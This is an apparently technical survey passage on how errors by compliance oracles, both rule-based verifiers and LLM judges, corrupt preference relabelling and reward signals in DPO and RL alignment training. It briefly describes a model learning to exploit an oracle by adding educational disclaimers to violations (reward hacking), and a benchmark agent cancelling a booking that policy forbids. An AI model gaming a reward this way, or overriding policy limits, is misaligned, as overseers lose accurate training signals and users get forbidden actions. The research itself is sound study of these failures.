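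*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used rule-based verifiers on answers to problems from four datasets. GPT-4o supplied the reference labels, which matched human judgements with a kappa of 0.93. More than 99% of the answers that the verifiers accepted were correct, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average. They rejected about 22% on the hardest dataset, and one verifier rejected 53% on general science questions. The verifiers often failed to recognise equivalent forms, such as "180 minutes" for "3 hours". False rejections also became more common as the models writing the answers got stronger, because stronger models solve harder problems, whose answers take more complicated forms.

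In *TinyV* (2025), Xu, Li and colleagues examined 226,000 answers that one such verifier had rejected. They counted a rejection as wrong only if two language models both judged the answer correct, and a manual check of 200 of these cases found one mistake. By this count, 38.5% of the rejected answers were correct, though the abstract loosely describes this as a share of all responses. Differences in language and formatting were the most common causes. This matters for triage because a checker that almost never accepts a wrong answer can still be wrong about nearly two in five of the answers it flags.

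Some of these failures are trivial. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote about 5,000 correct answers without changing their mathematical meaning, so every rejection was an error. Four verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two configurations of the same software library accepted 53.8% and 79.9%, and they disagreed on half of the cases. Whitespace and punctuation caused most of the failures in both configurations, and one configuration could accept an expression but reject it with a full stop at the end. Real models don't produce these variants at the rates in the test, so the figures are not error rates for a training run. But they show that two implementations of the same simple criterion can disagree more often than the LLM judges of the Model Spec did.

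Xin also found a rule that accepts wrong answers. One verifier treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than one part in 10,000. For a whole number $n$ and the wrong answer $n + 1$, the relative difference is $1/n$, and

$$\frac{1}{n} \le 10^{-4} \quad \text{whenever} \quad n \ge 10{,}000.$$

The verifier rejected every off-by-one answer below 10,000 and accepted every one of 10,000 or more, so its average false pass rate of 16% on these answers doesn't describe its performance in either range.

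Language models used as verifiers tend to err in the other direction. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and concluded that answer-matching rules mostly reject right answers, while models that write out a judgement mostly accept wrong ones. In one direct comparison on MATH-500, a standard set of problems, the rule was better on both counts:

| Verifier on MATH-500 | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
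|---|---|---|
| Rule | 10.4% | 0% |
| Language model | 16.2% | 33.6% |

Models do better than rules on answers whose form a rule can't handle. Huang and colleagues gave several small models only the answers that a rule had not accepted. A general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model accepted 59% of the correct answers among them, and 21% of the answers it accepted were wrong. The best specially trained verifier accepted 86% of the correct answers, and 10% of the answers it accepted were wrong.

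LLM judges also have weaknesses that rules lack. Gupta and Joshi describe tests in which the "answer" was a single symbol or an empty opening phrase. A rule that finds no number in a response rejects it, but Llama-3-70B accepted such responses 80.6% of the time on average, GPT-4o 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. All three are older models, so current judges may accept such responses less often.

Gupta and Joshi trace the exceptions to these tendencies to what a checker tests. Software tests are also rules, but they cover only some of the ways a program can fail. On 28.5% of sampled tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, an automated attacker found a known-incorrect repair that passed the tests. A policy rule that tests only part of a clause would have the same weakness.

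### Scoring what an agent did

When a model acts through software tools, code can directly check the log of its actions. The benchmark tau2-bench simulates customer service at companies such as an airline and an online shop. An agent talks to a simulated customer and can change a database, but it must follow a written policy that forbids some of what customers request. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compared several ways of scoring the same 2,160 conversations. Two agents, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, each attempted 90 tasks three times at each of four levels of safeguards.

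The benchmark's built-in scoring compares the final database and the required actions with a prepared answer. An LLM judge, GPT-4.1-mini, read the transcript and returned pass or fail, once without the policy document and once with it. A few lines of code, which Im calls the boundary evaluator, compared whether the task called for a change to the database with whether the agent made one.

These methods can give different results for the same conversation. In one example, a customer asks to cancel a reservation that the policy does not allow the agent to cancel. The agent cancels it anyway, and the conversation ends politely. The LLM judge passed the conversation, the built-in scoring failed it, and the boundary evaluator labelled it a "premature commitment", meaning a change the agent should not have made.

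Im and a colleague then labelled 120 conversations without seeing the automated verdicts. For each one, they judged separately whether the agent handled the task correctly, followed the policy, and made the right decision about changing the database. Im also ran a much stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same 120. The table shows each method's agreement with the final human labels, weighted to represent all 2,160 conversations.

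| Evaluator | Task handled correctly | Policy followed | Right decision on changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in scoring | 81.8% | 65.3% | 75.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.4% | 67.2% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini with policy | 62.2% | 67.1% | 60.0% |
| Boundary evaluator | 76.6% | 59.5% | 70.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7% | 59.9% | 67.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 58.0% | 46.0% | 55.7% |
| Always answering "yes" | 56.8% | 68.8% | 55.6% |

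On policy compliance, every method scored below a program that labels every conversation compliant. Most of the gaps could be due to chance, since the 95% intervals extend about ten points either way. The exception is GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy, which scored 46.0% (95% interval 36.0% to 56.3%).

The low scores are partly due to the study's design. Each method returned one pass-or-fail verdict per conversation, and Im compared that verdict with all three human labels. If an agent follows the policy but mishandles the request, a single verdict can't match both the policy label and the label for handling the request. An oracle that judged only policy compliance might do better.

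That can't fully explain the result for GPT-5.6 Sol. The annotators found 55 conversations correct on all three questions. GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly failed 11 of these without the policy document and 40 with it. GPT-4.1-mini wrongly failed none of them with the document, but it also passed most of the bad conversations. Im concludes that the policy document made the stronger judge stricter but no better at telling good conversations from bad ones. If an oracle wrongly flagged 40 of every 55 compliant old winners, triage would send most of them to the Invert and Punish sets.

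The human labels on this question are not very reliable either. In the first round, the two annotators agreed on policy compliance in 65.0% of conversations, with a kappa of 0.317. They then met and decided that a conversation complies if its final state complies, even if the agent made and corrected a misstep. After they independently relabelled all 120 conversations, agreement rose to 74.2%, but kappa fell slightly to 0.306, because both annotators answered "compliant" more often and the agreement expected by chance rose from about 49% to 63%. They settled the remaining disagreements by discussion. A judge that requires an agent to follow every procedural step would fail some conversations that this criterion passes, so some of GPT-5.6 Sol's 40 apparent errors may come from a stricter reading of the policy.

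The boundary evaluator caught all 11 premature commitments that the annotators confirmed. It could not have missed any, because Im's definition of a premature commitment requires a change that the task did not call for, and the evaluator flags every such change. GPT-4.1-mini wrongly passed all 11 with or without the policy, while GPT-5.6 Sol passed 6 without the policy and none with it. The boundary evaluator caught only 24 of the wider set of 53 wrong decisions about changing the database. In most of the others, the agent made a change that the task called for but got its content or timing wrong.

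It also relies on an annotation that says whether each task should lead to a change. For a request that the policy forbids, this annotation already includes most of what a compliance oracle would have to work out. A developer relabelling old data would have to supply the annotation for every type of request.

Other results on the benchmark support the finding that LLM judges struggle with these transcripts. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested five judge models on conversations in which the agent appears to have succeeded but has not. The best configuration ranked a real success above a false one only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. No judge exceeded 65% even when given the full specification of the correct outcome.

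### Turning clauses into rules

Im suggests converting each policy clause into a test on individual events in the log, and separating out the clauses that are open to interpretation. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a system that does much of this. A language model reads the policy once and proposes rules, each of which combines a condition from a fixed list with the tools it applies to. For example, the airline clause "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" becomes a rule that blocks the tool for changing flights when the booking is in basic economy. Code then applies the rules to every action without calling a model.

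The language model can misread the policy while writing the rules, and the code then repeats the mistake on every case. Structural defects appeared in 37% of the proposed airline rules and 13% of the retail rules. One clause requires the agent to authenticate the customer before doing anything else. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the tools that perform it, so no conversation could have got past the first step.

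Automatic checks caught defects of that sort by comparing each rule with the list of tools, but they can't catch a rule that runs but misstates the policy. For example, a telecoms policy tells the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The resulting rule blocked payment requests when a bill was overdue, the only time an agent should send one. When Yu and colleagues replayed earlier conversations that had ended successfully, the rule blocked 47 of 49 payment requests. An LLM judge that misread the clause this way on some responses would produce scattered bad labels, whereas the inverted rule is easy to spot in a replay because it gets almost every case wrong.

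Whoever writes a rule in code must also settle ambiguities that a judge can leave unresolved. The airline policy requires the customer's confirmation before the agent changes a booking, but its wording evidently leaves open whether each change needs its own confirmation or one can cover several. Under the first reading, 66.3% of the changes made by an agent without safeguards broke the encoded clauses, compared with 36.8% under the second. A rule applies its author's chosen reading to the whole dataset, so the labels will be consistent, but they may consistently differ from what the policy's writers meant.

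Yu (2026), in *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, used rules of this kind as a compliance oracle to label an agent's own past runs, then used the labels to select preference pairs for DPO training. The rules found violations in 71 of the 570 training runs in which the agent had completed the user's task. In 26 of those 71, the user had asked for the forbidden action. For instance, one banking rule blocks payments to recipients whom the user hasn't named and who don't appear in the account's history. When a user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, the account number appears only in the file, so the rule blocks the payment.

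The rule guards against attackers who plant account numbers in files. But the code checks where the number came from, not whether the user authorised the payment. Yu also reports false passes, because three rules depart from their clauses and so don't count some actions planted by attackers as violations. Yu says that such a checker applies its own conditions exactly, but that these may differ from what the policy's author intended.

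### Which clauses suit a rule

Rule-based checkers are best suited to clauses whose terms already exist as data. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) gives the example of an in-car assistant that must close any window more than 20% open when it turns on the air conditioning. Code can read each window's position and check whether the assistant closed those that were more than 20% open. If the paper's system can't validate the details of an action that a clause requires, it treats the clause as advice and does not enforce it.

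*Sapien* (2026), a policy language for agents, separates rule-based checks from LLM judgements in its grammar. Deterministic rules check the order of actions and compare data values, and a language model evaluates conditions that the policy's author wrote in ordinary language. NOMOS leaves out clauses about what an agent may say.

In response policies, code is well suited to checking clauses such as word limits, required formats, and fixed wording like a mandatory notice. Even these checks need to allow for small variations in formatting or wording. A checker that looks for a crisis line's number in one format will flag a response that adds a space. Clauses about purpose, tone or quality need judgement, and they make up most of the revised PKU-SafeRLHF policy.

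The way careful readers disagree about a clause helps to show whether code can check it. If they disagree only about what the clause requires, as with the airline's confirmations, the policy's writers can choose a reading and a programmer can implement it. If they agree on what the clause means but still disagree about whether particular responses comply, a rule will produce consistent labels, but only by ignoring whatever the readers disagree about.

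Rules can only partly check many clauses. For example, the revised SynthValueBench policy forbids the model to describe alternative medicines. A search for "homeopathic" would correctly flag a recommendation of a homeopathic remedy, but it would also flag a statement that the model can't discuss homeopathic treatments, and it would miss a recommendation of a herbal remedy that isn't on the list of search terms. Using an LLM judge for such a clause reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them, since GPT-5.5 made similar word-matching mistakes on SafePyramid.

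## How wrong verdicts spread through the training sets

Most published error rates describe verdicts on single responses. Triage combines two verdicts, one on the old winner and one on the old loser, so its mistakes follow a different pattern. Suppose the false pass rate $a$ and the false flag rate $b$ are the same for winners and losers, and mistakes on the two responses in a pair are independent.

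A pair belongs in the Invert set when its winner breaks the new policy and its loser complies. The oracle flags the winner of such a pair with probability $1-a$ and passes the loser with probability $1-b$, so the pair reaches the Invert set with probability $(1-a)(1-b)$. The pair goes to Punish if the oracle flags both responses, and to Retain if the oracle passes the winner, whatever its verdict on the loser. The same steps give the other rows of the table.

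| Correct set for the pair | Sent to Invert | Sent to Punish | Sent to Retain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invert | $(1-a)(1-b)$ | $(1-a)b$ | $a$ |
| Punish | $a(1-a)$ | $(1-a)^2$ | $a$ |
| Retain, both responses compliant | $b(1-b)$ | $b^2$ | $1-b$ |
| Retain, loser non-compliant | $ab$ | $b(1-a)$ | $1-b$ |

### A worked example

In an invented dataset of 10,000 pairs, 1,000 belong in Invert, 1,000 in Punish, and 4,000 in each of the two Retain rows. The oracle in this example has $a = b = 10\%$.

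| Correct set for the pair | Sent to Invert | Sent to Punish | Sent to Retain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invert | 810 | 90 | 100 |
| Punish | 90 | 810 | 100 |
| Retain, both responses compliant | 360 | 40 | 3,600 |
| Retain, loser non-compliant | 40 | 360 | 3,600 |
| Total | 1,300 | 1,300 | 7,400 |

The oracle puts 1,180 pairs (11.8%) in the wrong set, close to its 10% error rate on single responses. Most of these errors are in Invert and Punish, the two sets meant to change the model's behaviour. Each receives 1,300 pairs, of which 490 (38%) belong elsewhere, compared with 200 of the 7,400 pairs (3%) in Retain.

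As with the precision of single verdicts, the cause is the low base rate. The oracle correctly flags 1,800 of the 2,000 non-compliant winners but also wrongly flags 800 of the 8,000 compliant ones. If a smaller policy change left only 200 pairs in each conflict set and 4,800 in each Retain row, the same oracle would send 660 pairs to Invert, and 162 of them (25%) would belong there.

False passes and false flags do different damage. The next table varies their rates for the original 10,000 pairs. The last row uses gpt-oss-120b's rates on Cisneros-Velarde's deliberately difficult requests, so it is closer to a bad case than a typical one.

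| False pass rate | False flag rate | Share of Invert that belongs | Share of Punish that belongs | Pairs in Retain with a non-compliant winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 62% | 62% | 200 |
| 10% | 2% | 83% | 90% | 200 |
| 2% | 10% | 69% | 64% | 40 |
| 8% | 46% | 29% | 22% | 160 |

Reducing false flags leaves fewer mislabelled examples in the conflict sets, and reducing false passes leaves fewer in Retain. A developer who can reduce only one of the two rates therefore has to decide which set matters more.

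### Which mistakes do the most harm

The worst mistake affects only 40 pairs. In these, the winner complies and the loser doesn't, but the oracle gets both verdicts wrong, so the pair goes to Invert. Training then teaches the model to prefer a violation to a compliant answer. This mistake takes two errors, so if the errors are independent, its probability is $ab$, which is small when both rates are small.

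Another 90 pairs in Invert have two non-compliant responses. Reversing them teaches the model to prefer one violation to another. The model may learn this without producing either one more often, or it may become more likely to produce the response that was rejected before the reversal.

The 200 pairs misplaced in Retain train the model to keep preferring a winner that the new policy forbids. The model gets no worse on these cases, because the pairs teach it nothing new. But they hinder the policy change in the cases where it matters, and half of them would have supplied a compliant alternative if they had been placed in Invert.

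The largest group is the 490 misplaced pairs in Punish. Each contains at least one compliant response, and 40 contain two, so training suppresses 530 compliant responses. This mostly reduces helpfulness, although some of the resulting refusals would violate a policy that requires certain kinds of help. With TRACE's optional corrections, training instead favours a new response over the old winner. This is right for the 90 pairs that belonged in Invert, provided the new response complies, but in the other 400 it trains the model to avoid a compliant winner.

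The remaining 360 pairs in Invert have two compliant responses. Reversing them keeps the model within the policy but undoes a preference that annotators may have had good reasons for, such as accuracy or clarity. These pairs outnumber the 40 worst mistakes nine to one, so a developer who checked only for new violations would miss most of the damage in Invert.

### Errors shared by both responses

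Assuming that errors are independent is optimistic, because both responses answer the same prompt and often fall under the same clause. Errors can be correlated in at least two ways, which have quite different effects.

An oracle that misapplies a clause may misjudge both responses in a pair. In the SafePyramid example about the Euralia Privacy Act, an oracle that ignores the exception flags the answer that includes the required warning and passes the refusal. If annotators had preferred the answer, triage would reverse the pair, and the model would learn to refuse.

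An oracle may also be too strict or too lenient about a whole topic. If it flags every mention of alternative medicine, for example, it will often flag both responses in a pair.

The table compares extreme versions of these patterns on the same 10,000 pairs. In the middle column, the oracle is wrong about both responses in 10% of pairs and right about both in the rest. In the last column, it flags both responses in 10% of pairs regardless of content, passes both in another 10%, and is right about the rest. The false pass and false flag rates are 10% in every column.

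| | Independent errors | Wrong about both or neither | Too strict or too lenient on whole pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invert pairs that belong | 810 of 1,300 | 900 of 1,300 | 800 of 800 |
| Punish pairs that belong | 810 of 1,300 | 900 of 1,300 | 900 of 1,800 |
| Pairs that teach a violation over a compliant answer | 40 | 400 | 0 |
| Compliant responses that training suppresses | 530 | 800 | 1,300 |
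| Pairs in the wrong set | 1,180 | 1,000 | 1,100 |

An oracle with independent errors misplaces the most pairs, but one that gets both responses in a pair wrong makes the worst mistake ten times as often. An oracle that is too strict or too lenient on whole pairs never makes that mistake, but half of its Punish set is wrong. A developer who audited single responses would measure 90% accuracy in all three cases, and could distinguish them only by labelling both responses in each pair.

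### TRACE's impact weights

TRACE gives each conflict pair its own weight in training, and Sen Sharma and colleagues state in their slides that "noisy conflicts are down-weighted". If the weights reliably did this, they would remove much of the contamination in Invert and Punish.

To calculate the weights, TRACE first assembles a reference batch of preference pairs that represent the new policy. The batch has 100 pairs in the example command in the published code. TRACE computes the gradient of the DPO loss on this batch, $g_{\text{ref}}$, which describes how the loss responds to small changes in the model's parameters. It then computes the gradient $g_i$ of each conflict pair's own loss and takes the dot product:

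$$w_i = g_{\text{ref}} \cdot g_i$$

The weight is positive if a small training step on pair $i$ would also reduce the loss on the reference batch. In the final algorithm, Sen Sharma and colleagues set negative weights to zero and rescale the others to sum to one. (The preprint's algorithm weighted only Punish pairs and kept negative weights, which would have trained the model toward responses it was supposed to suppress.)

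The dot product is a simplification. In the theory that Sen Sharma and colleagues adapt from U2A, an earlier unlearning method, the benefit of training on a pair also depends on the inverse of a matrix of second derivatives. That matrix is far too large to compute for a language model, so they replace it with a multiple of the identity matrix, which assumes that the loss curves equally in every direction.

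For Invert pairs, the formula has a simple interpretation. Let $v = \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_+|x) - \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_-|x)$, where $y_+$ is the response that training favours and $y_-$ the one it disfavours. Before training, the gradient of the DPO loss on a pair is $-\frac{\beta}{2}v$, so the weight before rescaling is

$$w_i = \frac{\beta^2}{4} \sum_{k} v_k \cdot v_i,$$

where the sum runs over the reference batch. Each reference pair in effect votes on pair $i$. The vote is positive if the two pairs push the model in similar directions and negative if they push in opposite ones.

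Voting can remove scattered mistakes. Suppose all pairs of one kind push the model in the direction $v$ when their order is right and $-v$ when it is wrong, and no other kind of pair affects this direction. If the reference batch has $n$ pairs of this kind and a share $q$ of them are in the wrong order, the votes on a correct pair add up to an amount proportional to

$$n(1-q) - nq = n(1-2q),$$

and those on a wrong pair to the negative of that. When $q$ is below one half, wrong pairs get a negative total and TRACE drops them. When $q$ is above one half, TRACE drops the correct pairs and keeps the wrong ones.

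An oracle that misreads a clause can easily push $q$ above one half for the cases the clause covers, because the reference batch comes from the same triaged sets. Up to a third of the batch is Retain pairs in their old order, and up to a third is Invert pairs in reversed order. The rest are Punish pairs, in which the old winner loses to a response the oracle called compliant. Sen Sharma and colleagues call this batch the gold standard, but the algorithm includes no human check. If errors are independent, as in the worked example, about 26 of the 100 reference pairs would come from the wrong set.

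Another weakness of the Punish part of the batch is that the algorithm picks the compliant response at random from the whole pool, so that response will usually answer a different prompt. Such a pair can indicate that the old winner is bad, but it gives little information about what a good answer to the original prompt would be.

The weights could also suppress correct pairs. SynthValueBench's new policy requires confrontational criticism where the old one required politeness. Retain pairs from other topics may still favour a polite response over a rude one, and they would then lower the weights of the pairs that teach the new rule. Whether this happens depends on how similar the model's gradients are across topics. A batch of 100 pairs also can't represent every clause of a long policy, so the weights for rare clauses would depend mostly on pairs about something else.

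Even perfect weights would leave some errors in place. TRACE doesn't weight Retain pairs, so the 200 that anchor the model to a violation keep their full effect. A compliant winner that the oracle wrongly flagged may get a weight of zero, but TRACE doesn't move it back to Retain, where it would help preserve the old behaviour.

The weights do improve the measured results. When Sen Sharma and colleagues removed them, target policy agreement for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 70.7% to 62.8%. However, GPT-4o supplied both the labels and the scores, so this gain doesn't establish that the weights filter out GPT-4o's mistakes. They may help mainly by concentrating training on the pairs with the largest effect.

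### Correcting for a known share of reversed pairs

In their slides, Sen Sharma and colleagues compare TRACE with robust DPO as another way to handle an imperfect oracle. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) assume that the winner and loser of each pair are swapped with the same known probability $e$, below one half, regardless of the pair's content.

Write $\ell$ for the DPO loss on a pair in the right order and $\ell'$ for the loss on the same pair reversed. Ordinary DPO on the noisy data then minimises, on average,

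$$(1-e)\,\ell + e\,\ell'.$$

At the start of training, the gradients from correct and flipped labels are opposite, so the average gradient points in the right direction but is only $1-2e$ times as large as it would be with clean data. Later in training, a wider gap $\Delta$ between the winner and the loser always lowers the loss if the labels are clean. With noisy labels, the average gradient reaches zero when $\sigma(\beta\Delta) = 1-e$. For $\beta = 0.3$, that happens at a gap of about 7.3 when $e$ = 10% and about 1.4 when $e$ = 40%. The model still learns the right order, but with a smaller gap.

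Robust DPO removes this bias. If $\ell_{\text{obs}}$ is the loss on the pair as labelled and $\ell_{\text{rev}}$ the loss with the labels exchanged, the corrected loss is

$$\hat{\ell} = \frac{(1-e)\,\ell_{\text{obs}} - e\,\ell_{\text{rev}}}{1-2e}.$$

A pair has the right label with probability $1-e$ and the wrong one with probability $e$. Averaging over the two cases gives

$$\frac{\big[(1-e)^2 - e^2\big]\,\ell + \big[e(1-e) - e(1-e)\big]\,\ell'}{1-2e} = \ell,$$

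because $(1-e)^2 - e^2 = 1-2e$. On average, the developer is therefore training on the clean loss.

The correction makes the model learn more aggressively from every pair, including the reversed ones, without identifying which labels are wrong. It relies on most pairs being correct. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that a flip rate of $e$ multiplies the error in the learned parameters by $1/(1-2e)$, and that matching the performance of clean data takes about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many pairs. That is 1.6 times as many at a 10% flip rate and 25 times as many at 40%. The data requirement assumes a simplified model whose log-probabilities are linear in its parameters, up to normalisation, and a starting model that covers the relevant responses well. For neural networks, their bound on the error doesn't shrink to zero however much data the developer has.

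Robust DPO also doesn't fit triage very well. In the worked example's Invert set, 810 pairs are in the right order and 40 have a violation as the new winner. Counting only these pairs, $e$ is about 5%. If the old preference still gives the right order when both responses comply, the 360 pairs in which both comply are also reversed, and $e$ rises to 33%. The other 90 pairs contain two violations and have no right order under the policy. To set $e$, a developer would have to decide what counts as a reversed pair. In the Punish set, the original loss has no winner, so there is nothing to reverse.

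### How much random noise preference training can tolerate

Robust DPO changes the loss to correct for noisy labels. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) study what happens without such a correction. They analyze how often a model trained with DPO or one of several related methods would rank a new pair incorrectly after the limited number of training steps usual in practice.

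In their setup, every pair offers the same two one-token responses, and the prompt determines which is right. The model represents each prompt as a point on a high-dimensional sphere. Prompts that call for one response cluster around one direction and prompts that call for the other cluster around another. Each training label is wrong independently with probability $e$. If the clusters are tight and far enough apart, the ranking error stays close to zero as long as

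$$e \le \frac{1}{2} - C\,\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs, $\gamma$ measures how tight the clusters are, and $C$ is a constant that the informal version of the theorem leaves unspecified. The square root falls from 0.083 for 1,000 pairs to 0.022 for 20,000, so with enough data training can tolerate flip rates surprisingly close to one half. As in the analysis of robust DPO, the data requirement grows at least in proportion to $1/(1-2e)^2$, leaving aside logarithmic factors. It also grows with $1/\gamma^2$, which makes loosely clustered data much more sensitive to noise.

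This is reassuring for broad rules, such as a ban on instructions for violence, because the model probably represents compliant and non-compliant cases very differently. It is less reassuring for exceptions. The revised PKU-SafeRLHF policy treats genuine and superficial educational framing differently, but the model may represent them as almost the same, and then even random errors would be hard to overcome. Full-length responses are also more varied than the two tokens in the theorem, so its thresholds are best read as a description of trends.

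### Verdicts used as rewards

TRACE fixes its labels before training. In reinforcement learning, the oracle instead judges new responses as the model produces them, and each verdict becomes a reward. Gupta and Joshi give a formula for the effect of errors in this setting. Let $r$ be 1 for a compliant response and 0 for a non-compliant one, and let the oracle pay 1 for every response it passes. A non-compliant response then earns $a$ on average, and a compliant one earns $1-b$. Both cases fit the expression

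$$\text{average reward} = a + (1-a-b)\,r.$$

Many current methods generate several responses to each prompt and subtract the group's average reward from each response's reward. The constant $a$ cancels, which leaves the true signal multiplied by $1-a-b$. (Some methods also divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, which adds another factor.) With both error rates at 10%, complying raises the expected reward by 0.8 instead of 1, and with the gpt-oss-120b rates used above, by 0.46.

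As long as $a+b$ is below 1, compliant responses receive more reward on average than non-compliant ones, and training moves the model in the right direction. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) builds a theory of training on the quantity $1-a-b$. When it is positive, noise mainly slows learning, and more computation can make up for it. When it is zero, the model learns nothing useful, and when it is negative, training makes the model worse. The paper also finds that, for a given value of $1-a-b$, false passes often do more damage than false flags. Gupta and Joshi add that the prediction of full recovery from noise assumes no penalty for moving away from the starting model. With such a penalty, which is common, training settles at a point that depends on $1-a-b$, so longer training may not fully make up for the noise.

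The same factor governs preference pairs with one compliant and one non-compliant response. The oracle ranks such a pair correctly with probability $(1-a)(1-b)$, ranks it the wrong way round with probability $ab$, and otherwise gives both responses the same verdict. The difference between the first two probabilities is

$$(1-a)(1-b) - ab = 1-a-b.$$

If the oracle is wrong about both responses 10% of the time and right about both otherwise, the average difference between its verdicts is still $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$, even though complete reversals are ten times as common as with independent errors. Such differences average out in a reward, but they lead triage to produce different training sets.

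### Why systematic errors escape the guarantees

All of these results depend on errors being random. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines an error as random if its probability depends only on whether the response is truly good or bad, and as systematic if it also depends on the prompt or on features of the response, such as a keyword. Nearly all the mistakes of LLM judges and rule-based checkers described above are systematic by this definition, including missed exceptions and word matching.

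The robust DPO formula shows what goes wrong. Suppose a developer corrects for an overall flip rate $e$, but pairs of one particular kind have their own flip rate $e_k$. For that kind, the corrected loss averages

$$\frac{(1-e-e_k)\,\ell + (e_k-e)\,\ell'}{1-2e}.$$

If $e_k = e$, this reduces to the clean loss $\ell$. But suppose 5% of the pairs depend on one exception, and the oracle reverses all of those pairs and no others. The overall flip rate is then 5%, and the formula gives about $-0.06\,\ell + 1.06\,\ell'$ for the affected pairs. Training therefore favours the wrong order on all of them, and initially pushes towards it 11% more strongly than it would without the correction.

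More data doesn't help either, because doubling the dataset doubles the number of wrong labels for the exception and adds no correct ones. Im and Li suggest that their theorem would still apply if each pair had its own flip probability, with the average replacing $e$. That is plausible when the probability doesn't depend on the pair's content. In this example, the average is only 5%, well within the theorem's limit, but the model has no correct examples of the exception to learn from.

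*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) drops the assumption of a single flip rate and uses a neural network to estimate a flip probability for each pair, based on its content and the relation between its two responses. This suits annotators who make more mistakes on some kinds of pairs than on others. It can't fully solve the problem for an oracle that always misapplies a clause, because the resulting labels are exactly those that a correct oracle would produce under a different policy. To distinguish the two situations, the developer needs information beyond the oracle's labels, such as human labels or a reliable reading of the policy text.

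Less extreme patterns of error also distort training. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tests label flips that depend on a pair's features when those features have a skewed distribution. The flipped labels pull the direction that DPO learns away from the true one. The paper's own method reduces the angle error only slightly, from 0.591 with DPO to 0.566, and no method recovers the direction at a flip rate of 40%. Gupta and Joshi report a similar limit in reinforcement learning, where a correction that worked for simpler noise failed on wrong reference answers taken from the model's own mistakes, even when it used the true noise rates.

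When verdicts are used as rewards, systematic errors can also cause the error rates to change during training. Suppose the oracle from the earlier example, which passes any violation with an educational disclaimer, catches all other violations and wrongly flags 5% of compliant responses. If 15% of the model's violations start with the disclaimer, the factor $1-a-b$ is 0.80 and training looks safe. But the disclaimer always earns a reward, so the model may learn to use it more. Once 60% of its violations include the disclaimer, the factor falls to 0.35. If they all do, it is −0.05, and violations earn slightly more reward than compliant answers. Error rates measured before training would not predict this. Egashira and colleagues found in controlled tests that training can collapse even when the initial false pass rate is very low.

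Fixed preference pairs prevent this feedback because the oracle never judges the new model's responses. The model can still learn the pattern in the labels and apply it to new prompts, but it can't make the labels worse.

Another approach is to plan for the worst case. Li, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models*, argue that random label noise is the wrong model for an oracle with structured errors. They study a setting in which the model generates new pairs during training, and allow the oracle's probability of preferring one response to differ from the true probability by up to $\rho$ on every pair, in whatever way does the most damage. The worst-case loss is then the ordinary loss plus a penalty,

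$$\rho\,\beta\,\mathbb{E}\,|\Delta(y_1,y_2)|,$$

where the average runs over pairs of responses sampled from the model. The penalty limits how strongly the model can come to favour one response over another, and it grows with the error that the developer wants to allow for.

The guarantee holds for any pattern of errors, but only if the errors are small enough. Li, Gaur and Aggarwal assume that the true preference probability is never very close to 0 or 1, and $\rho$ must be smaller than its distance from either. If a correct oracle would prefer the compliant response 95% of the time, $\rho$ must be below 5 percentage points. An oracle that always misapplies an exception is off by about 95 points on the pairs it affects.

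## What wrong labels do to the trained model

In theory, scattered labelling mistakes mostly weaken the training signal, while mistakes repeated on one kind of case teach the model a wrong rule. Researchers test this by training a model on deliberately corrupted labels and measuring how it behaves. Most of these experiments use scattered mistakes, which are easy to create, and TRACE's noise test appears to do the same.

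### TRACE with flipped labels

Sen Sharma and colleagues flipped 10% and then 20% of the triage labels and measured agreement with the target policy after training. They tested TRACE, DPO-Gold (full retraining on relabelled pairs) and U2A, the unlearning method that only suppresses responses.

| Labels flipped | DPO-Gold | TRACE | U2A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.8% | 70.2% | 55.8% |
| 10% | 69.9% | 67.4% | 55.3% |
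| 20% | 62.4% | 61.5% | 54.7% |

When both methods are trained with the same share of labels flipped, TRACE's lead over U2A shrinks from 14.4 points with no flips to 12.1 at 10% and 6.8 at 20%, a loss of more than half. TRACE's score falls by 2.8 points with the first 10% of flips and by 5.9 with the second, and DPO-Gold shows the same pattern. The paper describes TRACE's decline as graceful and notes that TRACE with 20% of labels flipped still beats U2A with none flipped, but U2A is a weak baseline that barely responds to the labels. The table has no error margins, so the final gap of 0.9 points between TRACE and DPO-Gold may be due to chance.

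The theory of random noise predicts losses of about this size. In this theory, flipping a fraction $e$ of the labels at random multiplies the data required by $1/(1-2e)^2$, so 20,000 pairs are equivalent to 12,800 clean ones at 10% noise and 7,200 at 20%. In a separate experiment on Llama-3.1-8B without added noise, TRACE reached 55.9% agreement with 5,000 pairs, 65.5% with 10,000 and 70.7% with 20,000. Interpolating between these results on a logarithmic scale gives 67.4% for 12,800 pairs and 61.0% for 7,200, close to the 67.4% and 61.5% measured in the noise test.

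Some of this closeness must be luck, because the rule comes from a simplified model and the two experiments may have used different models or datasets. The rule is still useful for thinking about random mistakes. Under it, getting 20% of labels wrong at random harms the trained model about as much as discarding nearly two-thirds of the data.

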